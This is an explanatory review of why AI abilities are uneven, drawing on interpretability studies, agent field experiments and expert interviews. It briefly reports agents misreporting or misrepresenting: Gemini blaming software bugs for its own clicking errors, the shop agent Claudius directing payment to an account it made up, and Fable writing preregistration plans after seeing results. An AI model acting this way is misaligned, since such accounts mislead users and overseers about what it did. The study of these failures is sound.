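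This low point lies exactly where the training data run out, as the uneven-training explanation predicts. The network was trained only on strings of symbols and was never given the goal of the game. A critic could say that a child who had watched a million solutions would recognize a finished puzzle, which is probably true, but the child would know that the tiles are supposed to end up in order.

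Practice also seems to matter more here than size. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four language models, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version of the sliding-tile puzzle with only 181,440 arrangements. The models could not use code or other tools, and none of them solved a single puzzle in the runs where they were given the valid moves at each step. Bhatia's far smaller network did much better on a harder puzzle.

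### Learning only the part that the task uses

Bhatia could identify what was missing from the training data but not what the network computed internally. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, a preprint dated 2 October 2026, Ioannis Tsiokos tried to measure these internal computations using a task in which every intermediate result has a known correct value.

Each board in the task has four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower computation adds up the weights in each slot, but the upper task uses only the first slot's total. A board is low if that total is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, neutral with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4. When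 it is on, the probabilities for low and high are swapped. The network has to give the probabilities for the next board.

Suppose the first slot receives weights of 9, 9 and 6. The total is 24, so the board is high and the switch goes on. If the next board is neutral, the switch stays on and the network should still predict that a high board is most likely. If the neutral board follows a low one instead, the network should predict the opposite. It therefore needs both the current total and a memory of earlier boards.

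Tsiokos used recurrent networks with about 40,000 adjustable connections. These networks process input one piece at a time and carry a summary forward. He trained them only on the upper task and never showed them the totals. He then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a slot's total from the network's internal activity. The table shows how often the probe was right.

| What the task needs | Total being read | Before training | After training |
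|---|---|---|---|
| First slot only | First slot | 26–37% | 97–98% |
| First slot only | Each of the other four | 24–37% | 5–10% |
| All five slots | Each of the five | 20–37% | 88–95% |

The part of the lower computation that the upper task used became readable, and the rest became harder to read. Some information about the other slots remained, since a more powerful probe still got about 38% of their totals right, down from about 60%. The last row comes from a task that differed in other ways too, so it is only suggestive.

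These networks were nearly perfect by the usual measure. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that knows the current board exactly but has no memory of earlier ones. Tsiokos then tested them on 576 constructed histories, each a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. The worst error in all three networks was about 0.25, which, by the measure he used, is also the distance between the correct probabilities with the switch on and with it off. So on its worst history, each network did about as badly as if it had the switch the wrong way round. Eight neutral boards in a row come up about once in 65,000 tries, so mistakes on such histories barely affect the average.

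Small networks could learn the exact lower rule. Tsiokos trained a separate one directly on the sums, and it was right on all 1,555 possible sequences of up to four weights in a slot. He then trained it further on the upper task alone, and after a single update the number of correct sequences fell to 393, 5 and 518 in three runs. When he stopped the upper task from changing this network, all 1,555 stayed correct. A network can learn an exact rule and lose it almost at once if training no longer rewards it.

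Gaps in the training data, as in Gans's model, can't be the whole explanation. With the same training examples, feeding the network's own learned totals into its prediction cut the number of boards it misread by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Some networks failed a few of the tests even when Tsiokos supplied exact totals, and he doesn't know why. The study is one author's preprint with three small networks per condition, and Tsiokos calls it an open question whether larger systems behave the same way.

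### Arithmetic by many small rules

For large models, the closest comparison is arithmetic, where the exact rule is also known. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal workings of four language models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to see how they answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

The researchers ran the prompt but replaced the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on another sum, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed, that part mattered. By repeating this across the 8-billion-parameter version, they found a small set of parts that accounted for 96% of its performance on these sums. In the later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 units per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

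Most of these units followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or fell within a certain range. For 226 − 68, for example, one rule might favour answers from 150 to 180, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers from 140 to 160. Only 158 fits all three. No single rule does the subtraction, and Nikankin and colleagues call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

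They could sort 91% of the most important units into rules of this kind. The model's accuracy averaged about 95% before any units were switched off. Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy by 29 points on sums where that rule applied, and by less on other sums. The researchers had expected the model to fail on sums that too few rules covered, but the sums it got wrong had more applicable units on average. Those units pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer.

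This is good evidence that the models used shortcuts, but the test made the school method hard to use. Llama 3 receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, not as the separate digits used in written subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process digits one at a time might give a different result. The models also had to answer immediately. A person with half a second to answer 226 − 68 would probably rely on rough size and the last digit too.

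### Exact rules in very small networks

The clearest example of a network learning an exact general rule also comes from arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers.

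The network first memorized its training pairs and failed on nearly all others. Much later in training, it began to get the other pairs right as well. When Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was doing, they found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle and added the rotations. For the numbers a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = sum over a few values of w of cos(w(a + b − c))

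where each w is a multiple of 2π/113. The cosine is largest when its argument is a whole number of turns. For the correct c this holds for every w at once, so the correct answer always gets the highest score. The method works for every pair, including those the network never saw.

Training included a steady penalty on large connection strengths. Memorizing thousands of separate answers takes many strong connections. The rotation method, a general rule, needs far fewer, so the penalty gradually favoured it. The researchers found that the late improvement depended on some pressure of this kind. The four language models in the heuristics study showed no such change of method. Nikankin and colleagues could follow the training of one of them step by step, and its heuristics appeared early and built up gradually.

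Nikankin and colleagues think it is unclear whether results from such small, specialized networks apply to general language models. Other researchers have found that language models also use wave-like patterns when adding, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as one part of the larger collection of heuristics.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to problems Kepler's rules don't cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer trained to predict planets' positions also learns something like Newton's law.

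Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters on the planets' successive coordinates. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on 1% of the true forces acting on the planets in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, but the forces this one predicted were badly wrong.

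In a larger version of the test, the researchers used software to search for the formula that best matched the network's predicted forces. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The software returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers repeated the search with a comparison system that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they got the correct law every time.

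The larger test was probably unfair. A planet's own mass barely affects its path, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also needs a stronger pull to turn. The network received only positions, rounded to about two million kilometres, so it had little chance of working out the masses that the formula requires. The first test doesn't have this problem, because the network mostly had to learn how the pull on a given planet changes as the planet moves around the sun.

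Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Like the networks in the layered task, it had kept about as much of the underlying state as its predictions required.

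*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit result to how Vafa's team had set up the training. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. To an untrained network, two neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as two random words. The paper found that the trained network had only partly learned which intervals lie next to each other, and that its internal representation of a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, a network can't work out a force that depends on distance.

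They also argued that the network could see too much of the past. With hundreds of earlier positions available, it can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Newton's law needs only the two latest positions. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + a × Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. Liu and colleagues gave transformers plain coordinates in place of tokens, added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up, and restricted them to the most recent positions. They report that these networks formed internal representations of Newton's forces, while networks with a long view of the past fitted ellipses.

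They did this on a simpler problem, with one planet at a time and the same central mass throughout. They also knew beforehand that Newton's law depends only on the recent past, so some of the insight came from them. But they didn't add a special reasoning component, and the transformer came closer to the law once they removed the easier way of making good predictions.

### When shortcuts would point to a missing ingredient

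Shortcuts are weak evidence that networks can't learn general rules, because closely related networks have learned such rules. Transformers learned the clock arithmetic exactly and, according to Liu and colleagues, learned to represent gravitational force. A small network learned Tsiokos's sums without error. A system's abilities can therefore be uneven even when all it lacks is training that rewards the whole rule.

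More data doesn't supply that reward by itself. The orbit network trained on 20 billion tokens, but ellipses predict positions about as well as gravity does, so another 20 billion would not have rewarded learning the law any more strongly. A million more random boards would leave Bhatia's network just as unable to recognize a finished puzzle. In both cases, the kinds of mistakes penalized in training matter more than the number of examples.

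A critic can draw the opposite conclusion. Newton already had ellipses that predicted the planets well, and nothing forced him to go further. He looked for a deeper rule because he wanted to know why the ellipses held. If a network finds the general rule only when someone arranges its training so that nothing else works, it may be missing the urge to look for one. But most people also stop at what works, so the comparison with Newton sets a standard that very few people meet. Almost eighty years passed between Kepler's ellipses and Newton's *Principia*, and many able astronomers used the ellipses in the meantime.

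The critics would have better evidence if models kept using shortcuts as they got larger. Nikankin and colleagues found shortcuts in both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, so making the model about nine times larger did not replace them with the method taught in school. But they studied only two sizes of one design, with the same tokenizer and similar training, and neither was trained to reason at length. A newer model that writes out a long subtraction column by column applies the general rule in its text, even if it still uses shortcuts for each single-digit step.

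A more decisive experiment would train models of several sizes on increasingly long sums, with each digit given separately, and then inspect each network. Shortcuts that estimate a sum's size and last digits aren't enough for forty-digit numbers, so training would strongly reward carrying. If the largest networks still relied on shortcuts and failed on slightly longer sums, the critics would have the sharp kind of evidence described earlier. If the larger networks switched to carrying, as the clock-arithmetic network switched to rotations, the shortcuts in today's models would look like a product of their training.

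Inspecting the leading models in this way isn't yet practical. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports claims by Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's connection strengths alone what the network did. They also said that Astra had repaired a known bug in a small language model by changing some of its connection strengths, and that the model's score on a popular mathematics test rose sixfold. If that holds up, most of the small model's weakness in mathematics came from one repairable fault. But the networks Astra examined are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

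## Field experiments and observations of AI systems at work

Researchers can't yet trace how a leading model reaches its answers, but they can watch it do a job. Jobs come with incomplete instructions and may take days, and whoever does one has to decide what matters and when the result is good enough. A weakness in judgment or in sustained work should therefore be easier to see in a job than in a benchmark. But most studies of AI systems at work cover only a few cases and have no control group, so it is often unclear why something went wrong.

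### Consultants working with GPT-4

The best-controlled study, also the oldest, tested people using AI rather than AI alone. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants, to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson on writing prompts.

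Some of the consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch, in 18 small tasks that the researchers expected to suit GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher. The other consultants had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. Without GPT-4, 84.5% got the right answer. In the two groups with GPT-4, 70.6% and 60.0% did, which is about 19 percentage points lower on average.

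Because the researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, the result can't show how common such tasks are in a consultant's week. The case resembles the car question because the spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion.

The 19 points also reflect both the model's mistake and the consultants' trust in the model. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, some AI answers look credible even when they are wrong. Many of the consultants didn't notice the mistake, though they were skilled and the problem was typical of their job.

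### Agents left to run things in 2025

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic set up the experiment with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people restocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. One customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When somebody pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly every customer worked for Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced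 an end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

The made-up account was a simple error that ordinary software could have caught by checking whether the account existed. Passing up an easy profit was closer to poor judgment, and bringing back the discounts was a failure to stick to a decision. So errors of judgment and of sustained work were already occurring in 2025, alongside the sillier ones that people remember.

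Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But the company also gave Claudius better records of what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. Anthropic thought these procedures helped a great deal, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models.

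Claudius was still easy to talk into things. It was ready to agree a price for onions months ahead of delivery until someone mentioned that American law bans trading in onion futures. Anthropic had added a second agent as a manager to impose discipline, but that agent approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Anthropic suspected that training the models to be helpful had led them to treat customers as a friend would. If that is right, training caused this weakness, and agents that have to bargain would need to be trained differently.

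AI Village, which the group AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives several models a computer each, a shared chat and a goal, such as raising money for charity, while the public watches online. In one episode, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place and attributed the failures to software bugs. The wrong diagnosis was arguably the worse mistake, because an agent that blames the software has no reason to aim more carefully. Later models are much better at operating a computer, judging by their OSWorld scores.

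### Research questions from unpublished papers

By 2026 agents could do much harder work, and researchers needed harder tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent and asked an author of the original paper to grade the result as a conference reviewer would. The agent couldn't have found the answer online or in its training data, and the reviewer had spent months on the same problem.

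One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to rented graphics processors. The reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personalities | Paper on tables |
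|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Later, when a new result seemed to overturn its main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. A year earlier, Gemini had misjudged this kind of question, whether a fault lay in the machine or in its own work. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so even specialists underestimated how well the agents would handle the engineering.

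The agents went wrong in deciding what to do next. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled the human authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The one working on tables rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

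The agents also made little use of good advice. A second copy of the model read each draft as a referee, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The models that Wu and colleagues tested behaved similarly when they recognized a trap in a question but still fell for it.

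To check whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The result was similar, though some of the data was better. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

In the main runs, a software bug forced the agent to restart five times on one paper and fourteen times on the other, and it lost some of its accumulated context each time. The two papers were about equally poor, which suggests that the restarts weren't the main reason for the poor quality, though two runs are too few to establish this.

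There was no human comparison either, since nobody gave a capable researcher the same question and six days, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions from people. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own favoured approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. The set-up also required a paper, so an agent with nothing to report had no way to say so. Still, both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, and both agents ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time. A rushed human researcher would probably have followed those rules.

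An earlier agent with a similar set-up had built and released an iPhone app by itself. The contrast suggests that the difficulty is with open-ended questions, not long projects as such.

### How often OpenAI's agents need help

Companies that use agents every day have many more cases, but outsiders can't inspect them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers rarely used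 the agents for high-level planning.

An intervention could be anything from a rescue to a one-line clarification, and human interns need help too. The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't measure how often agents failed even with help.

In November OpenAI published an update subtitled "The jagged frontier". Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The company cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). If researchers have learned what agents are good at and now delegate more of that work, the rate would rise even if the model had not changed.

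Agents succeeded by themselves on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The last category is engineering, so the results don't fit the view that agents have mastered engineering and lack only judgment. Code of this last kind has to work inside a large private system and run fast, and some of what a programmer needs to know about it may be unwritten and known only to colleagues, which is one of the causes Toner gives for lasting unevenness. By contrast, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues mostly worked with public tools, on projects they had started themselves.

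OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those working on the first stage of training credited people with every idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said that his idea only began to work well after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These answers are rough evidence, because people may remember their own contributions better than a machine's, but they suggest that AI is starting to contribute ideas in the first stage of training before it does in the other areas.

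### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and co-author of the consultants study, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), he called it almost an artificial general intelligence, in the limited sense of matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He wrote that its remaining gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made them harder to describe.

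In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering the 35 main works, with notes drawn from Auden's own criticism, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and dull, a fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained the poems' rhythms confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, which Fable then fixed in minutes. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

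In another test, Fable wrote an economics paper estimating that company registrations rose by about 17% in Colorado after the state cut its filing fee from 50 dollars to one, and fell by about 17% in the UK after a fee rise. On a first reading, Mollick judged the paper better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. Opus 4.8 had responded to criticism in much the same way, but added caveats instead of analyses. Both models addressed reviews point by point without considering what the paper as a whole needed.

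Some of the failures Mollick describes look simpler than he suggests. He told Fable to preregister the study, which means publishing the plan before doing the analysis so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. Fable kept its plans within the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Kirgis and colleagues found the same fault, a failure to carry out an explicit instruction. No human had fully checked the paper, so Mollick also can't rule out ordinary mistakes in it.

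Fable also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming public works. It screened 22 ideas, read the agendas of 201 local governments, and put its own chance of success at 20 to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his business students had produced the plan. He stopped the project before it had any customers, so nobody learned whether Fable would run the business better than Claudius ran the shop.

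His tests have no control group, and they reflect the taste and patience of one expert user with early access. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) recommended the post to sceptics but couldn't try any of the tests himself because the model cost too much.

### Judgment as a missing faculty or the next thing to train

Between Claudius and Fable, the failures people report shifted from slips to errors of judgment. This doesn't mean that judgment got worse. If the uneven-training explanation is right, mistakes that are easy to check, such as a made-up bank account, should disappear first, which makes mistakes that nobody can grade quickly, such as an unambitious research plan, more noticeable. This is roughly what happened. Someone who thinks an ingredient is missing would expect the same sequence, because they would say the missing ingredient is judgment and no amount of repair can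 supply it.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni takes the latter view in Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*. He writes that models have learned to count the letters in "strawberry", but that the hole at the centre of their abilities is as big as it was in 2022. He divides intelligence into an objective kind, for problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, and a subjective kind, for vague problems such as how to live well. In his view, only the objective kind can be trained. He thinks intelligence tests keep finding a single general factor because they test only the objective kind.

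Like the uneven-training explanation, his account puts the weakness where nobody can check the answer, but the two differ over whether training can ever fix it. The research experiments give a little reason to think it can, because the AI referees spotted many of the flaws that the human reviewers did. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI judge of research could provide the reward for reinforcement learning. But both papers the referees reviewed were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Someone would have to test whether the same referees can tell good papers from bad ones.

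It is also unclear whether "judgment" is a single ability. Dropping an idea too early, letting a paper grow to 182 pages, giving discounts to anyone who asks and building a dull website may have little in common except that all can be called failures of judgment. Kirgis and his co-authors watched the same agents and disagreed about whether the trouble was a lack of creativity, fixation on an early belief, or shortsightedness. Dreyfus, too, had found it easier to see that something was missing than to say what it was. Nobody has tracked whether these failures become less common together, as they should if one missing ability caused them all.

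Trouble with long projects may have a more ordinary cause. When software compresses an agent's record of its work, the agent can lose instructions from the first day. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC games depended heavily on how the software handled its memory, so some forgetting in week-long projects could be a software fault. Better notes may not be enough, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models, including Opus 4.8, played a complex board game 30 times with a notepad for lessons and didn't improve. People who stress continual learning point to results like this.

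The agents' poor sense of time could come from their training text, as Kirgis and colleagues suggest. People wrote that text, and a person needs weeks for revisions that an agent can make in an afternoon. An agent that has learned from human accounts how long work takes may consider a project finished when it has used only a fraction of its time. Such a mismatch between agents and their human examples would be expected under the human-comparison explanation, and records of agents' own work could correct it.

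There are some signs of progress on judgment too. More reasoning helped somewhat in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. When they first ran Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, it skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, published in June, Mollick (2026) called a paper by Claude Fable 5 the most sophisticated social science paper he had yet seen from an AI. By November he thought that a paper by Fable 5.2 was close to a real contribution, though these are one reader's impressions of different papers. Mastroianni gives no measurement for his claim that the hole hasn't shrunk. OpenAI's success rates are the closest to a measurement over time, but they cover only the tasks that its researchers chose to hand over.

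## Expert opinion on what is missing

Well-known researchers have named at least six different abilities that AI models may be missing. Several of them helped invent the methods they now criticise. Some also have money at stake, because they run companies that sell today's models or hope to replace them. The researchers argue mostly from comparisons with how people learn, since nobody has publicly shown that adding one of these abilities to a large model eliminates its weaknesses.

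### Poor generalization

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little effect on the economy. He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, it brings back the first.

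His explanation combines two causes, uneven training and poor generalization. Developers have to choose which tasks a model practises in reinforcement learning, and he suspected that they take ideas from the public tests because they want good scores at launch. This choice would matter much less if practice on test-like problems carried over to ordinary work, but he said that models generalize poorly.

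Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thought that models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. When Patel asked what the second student had before practising, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor. The comparison matches Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but it doesn't explain why models lack that efficiency.

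Sutskever accepted that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. But he argued that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people might "just have better machine learning, period." This is the best answer critics have to the defence based on Moravec's ideas. It isn't conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, and children get a decade or more of lessons in it.

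Sutskever came closest to naming what is missing when he talked about value functions. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suggested that emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. A similar estimate of progress might have helped the research agents that abandoned promising ideas within hours.

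But he also thought that a value function only makes learning faster, and that the fundamental problem was something else. When asked what principle would fix it, he said he had opinions but could not discuss them. His silence is understandable, since his company had raised 3 billion dollars to pursue its own approach, but it means outsiders cannot test his ideas.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the problem is real but probably unimportant. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that early language models had a similar problem. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction, and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalize. He expects reinforcement learning to produce the same improvement as developers move from mathematics competitions to many kinds of task. He granted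 that models need trillions of words, far more than people do, and suggested that training partly serves the purpose that evolution served for people.

Patel objected that companies wouldn't pay for practice environments that teach a model to use Slack, an office chat program, if it could pick up such skills by itself. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had inferred from this effort that models "still lack the critical core of learning". Amodei answered that the environments are meant to build general ability, not to cover every skill. The spending is consistent with both views. Measuring how much practice on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones would help distinguish them. Amodei said that Anthropic already sees substantial improvement of this kind, but he gave no figures. His remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing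 a novel.

### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that the main obstacle is models' lack of continual learning. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated their work 5 out of 10, which he found impressive, but it didn't improve with practice. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what the audience liked.

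Patel compared users who keep refining a prompt to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away after one mistake and writes better instructions for the next pupil, who has never touched the instrument. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Nobody would learn to play from this teacher, however good the instructions became.

Models do learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten several paragraphs of a draft, the model made good suggestions for the next ones, but it had lost that understanding by the end of the session. Software can save a summary, but he found that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. Losing what was learned would explain some of the failures in long jobs, such as the shop agent that agreed to stop giving discounts and soon offered them again. It doesn't explain the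 car question, which a user asks once and which takes no experience on the job to answer.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below the essay that the difference is one of degree. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He added that something else limits models on most useful tasks, since programming agents at the time fell short of a person given three hours, which is too little time to learn a job.

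In 2026, Amodei said that engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that the model hasn't worked there for a year, because it can read the whole code base at the start of a task. Patel answered that a code base is an unusually complete written memory, and that few other jobs have one. By then he rated models 7 out of 10 at picking clips. These are rough impressions, but they suggest that the models' starting level had risen while his complaint stayed the same.

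### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it. One reason they don't is that a neural network tends to lose old skills when it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it also affects large language models.

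A network with two connections shows the cause. The connections have strengths u and v, and the network's output is u times its first input plus v times its second. In the first lesson, the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2. Training that starts from zero reaches u = 1 and v = 1. In the second lesson, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Only u affects this output, so training raises u to 3 and leaves v at 1. The network now outputs 4 instead of 2 for the first lesson, which it had learned perfectly.

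The network could have learned both lessons, since u = 3 and v = −1 satisfy both. Training on the second lesson alone does not push v towards −1, but alternating between the two would reach those values. In a large model, too, each piece of knowledge is spread over many connections that other knowledge also uses, so an adjustment made for one purpose disturbs the other knowledge. The same thing happened in Tsiokos's experiment to the small network that lost most of its exact sums after a single update.

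The brain seems to avoid this by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns of cells that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly and works more like an artificial network. Developers have several substitutes:

- They mix old material with the new during retraining, which protects old skills but costs a lot.
- They freeze the main network and train a small set of extra connections on top of it, which works for small changes. Transformer compares these to sticky notes in a cookbook, and doubts that anyone could turn it into a motorcycle manual that way.
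- They leave the network alone and give it text to consult, either in a long prompt or from a searchable store.

Developers have reasons besides forgetting to freeze their models. If a chatbot changed with every conversation, malicious users could teach it racism. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, adds that many methods for testing and controlling AI assume a single, unchanging model. Developers might therefore hesitate to release a model that keeps learning, even if they solved forgetting. So the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for memory storage partly reflects a choice about how to release products.

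### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

In the summer of 2025, soon after Patel's essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". That December, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In February 2026, Amodei said there was a good chance it would be solved within a year or two.

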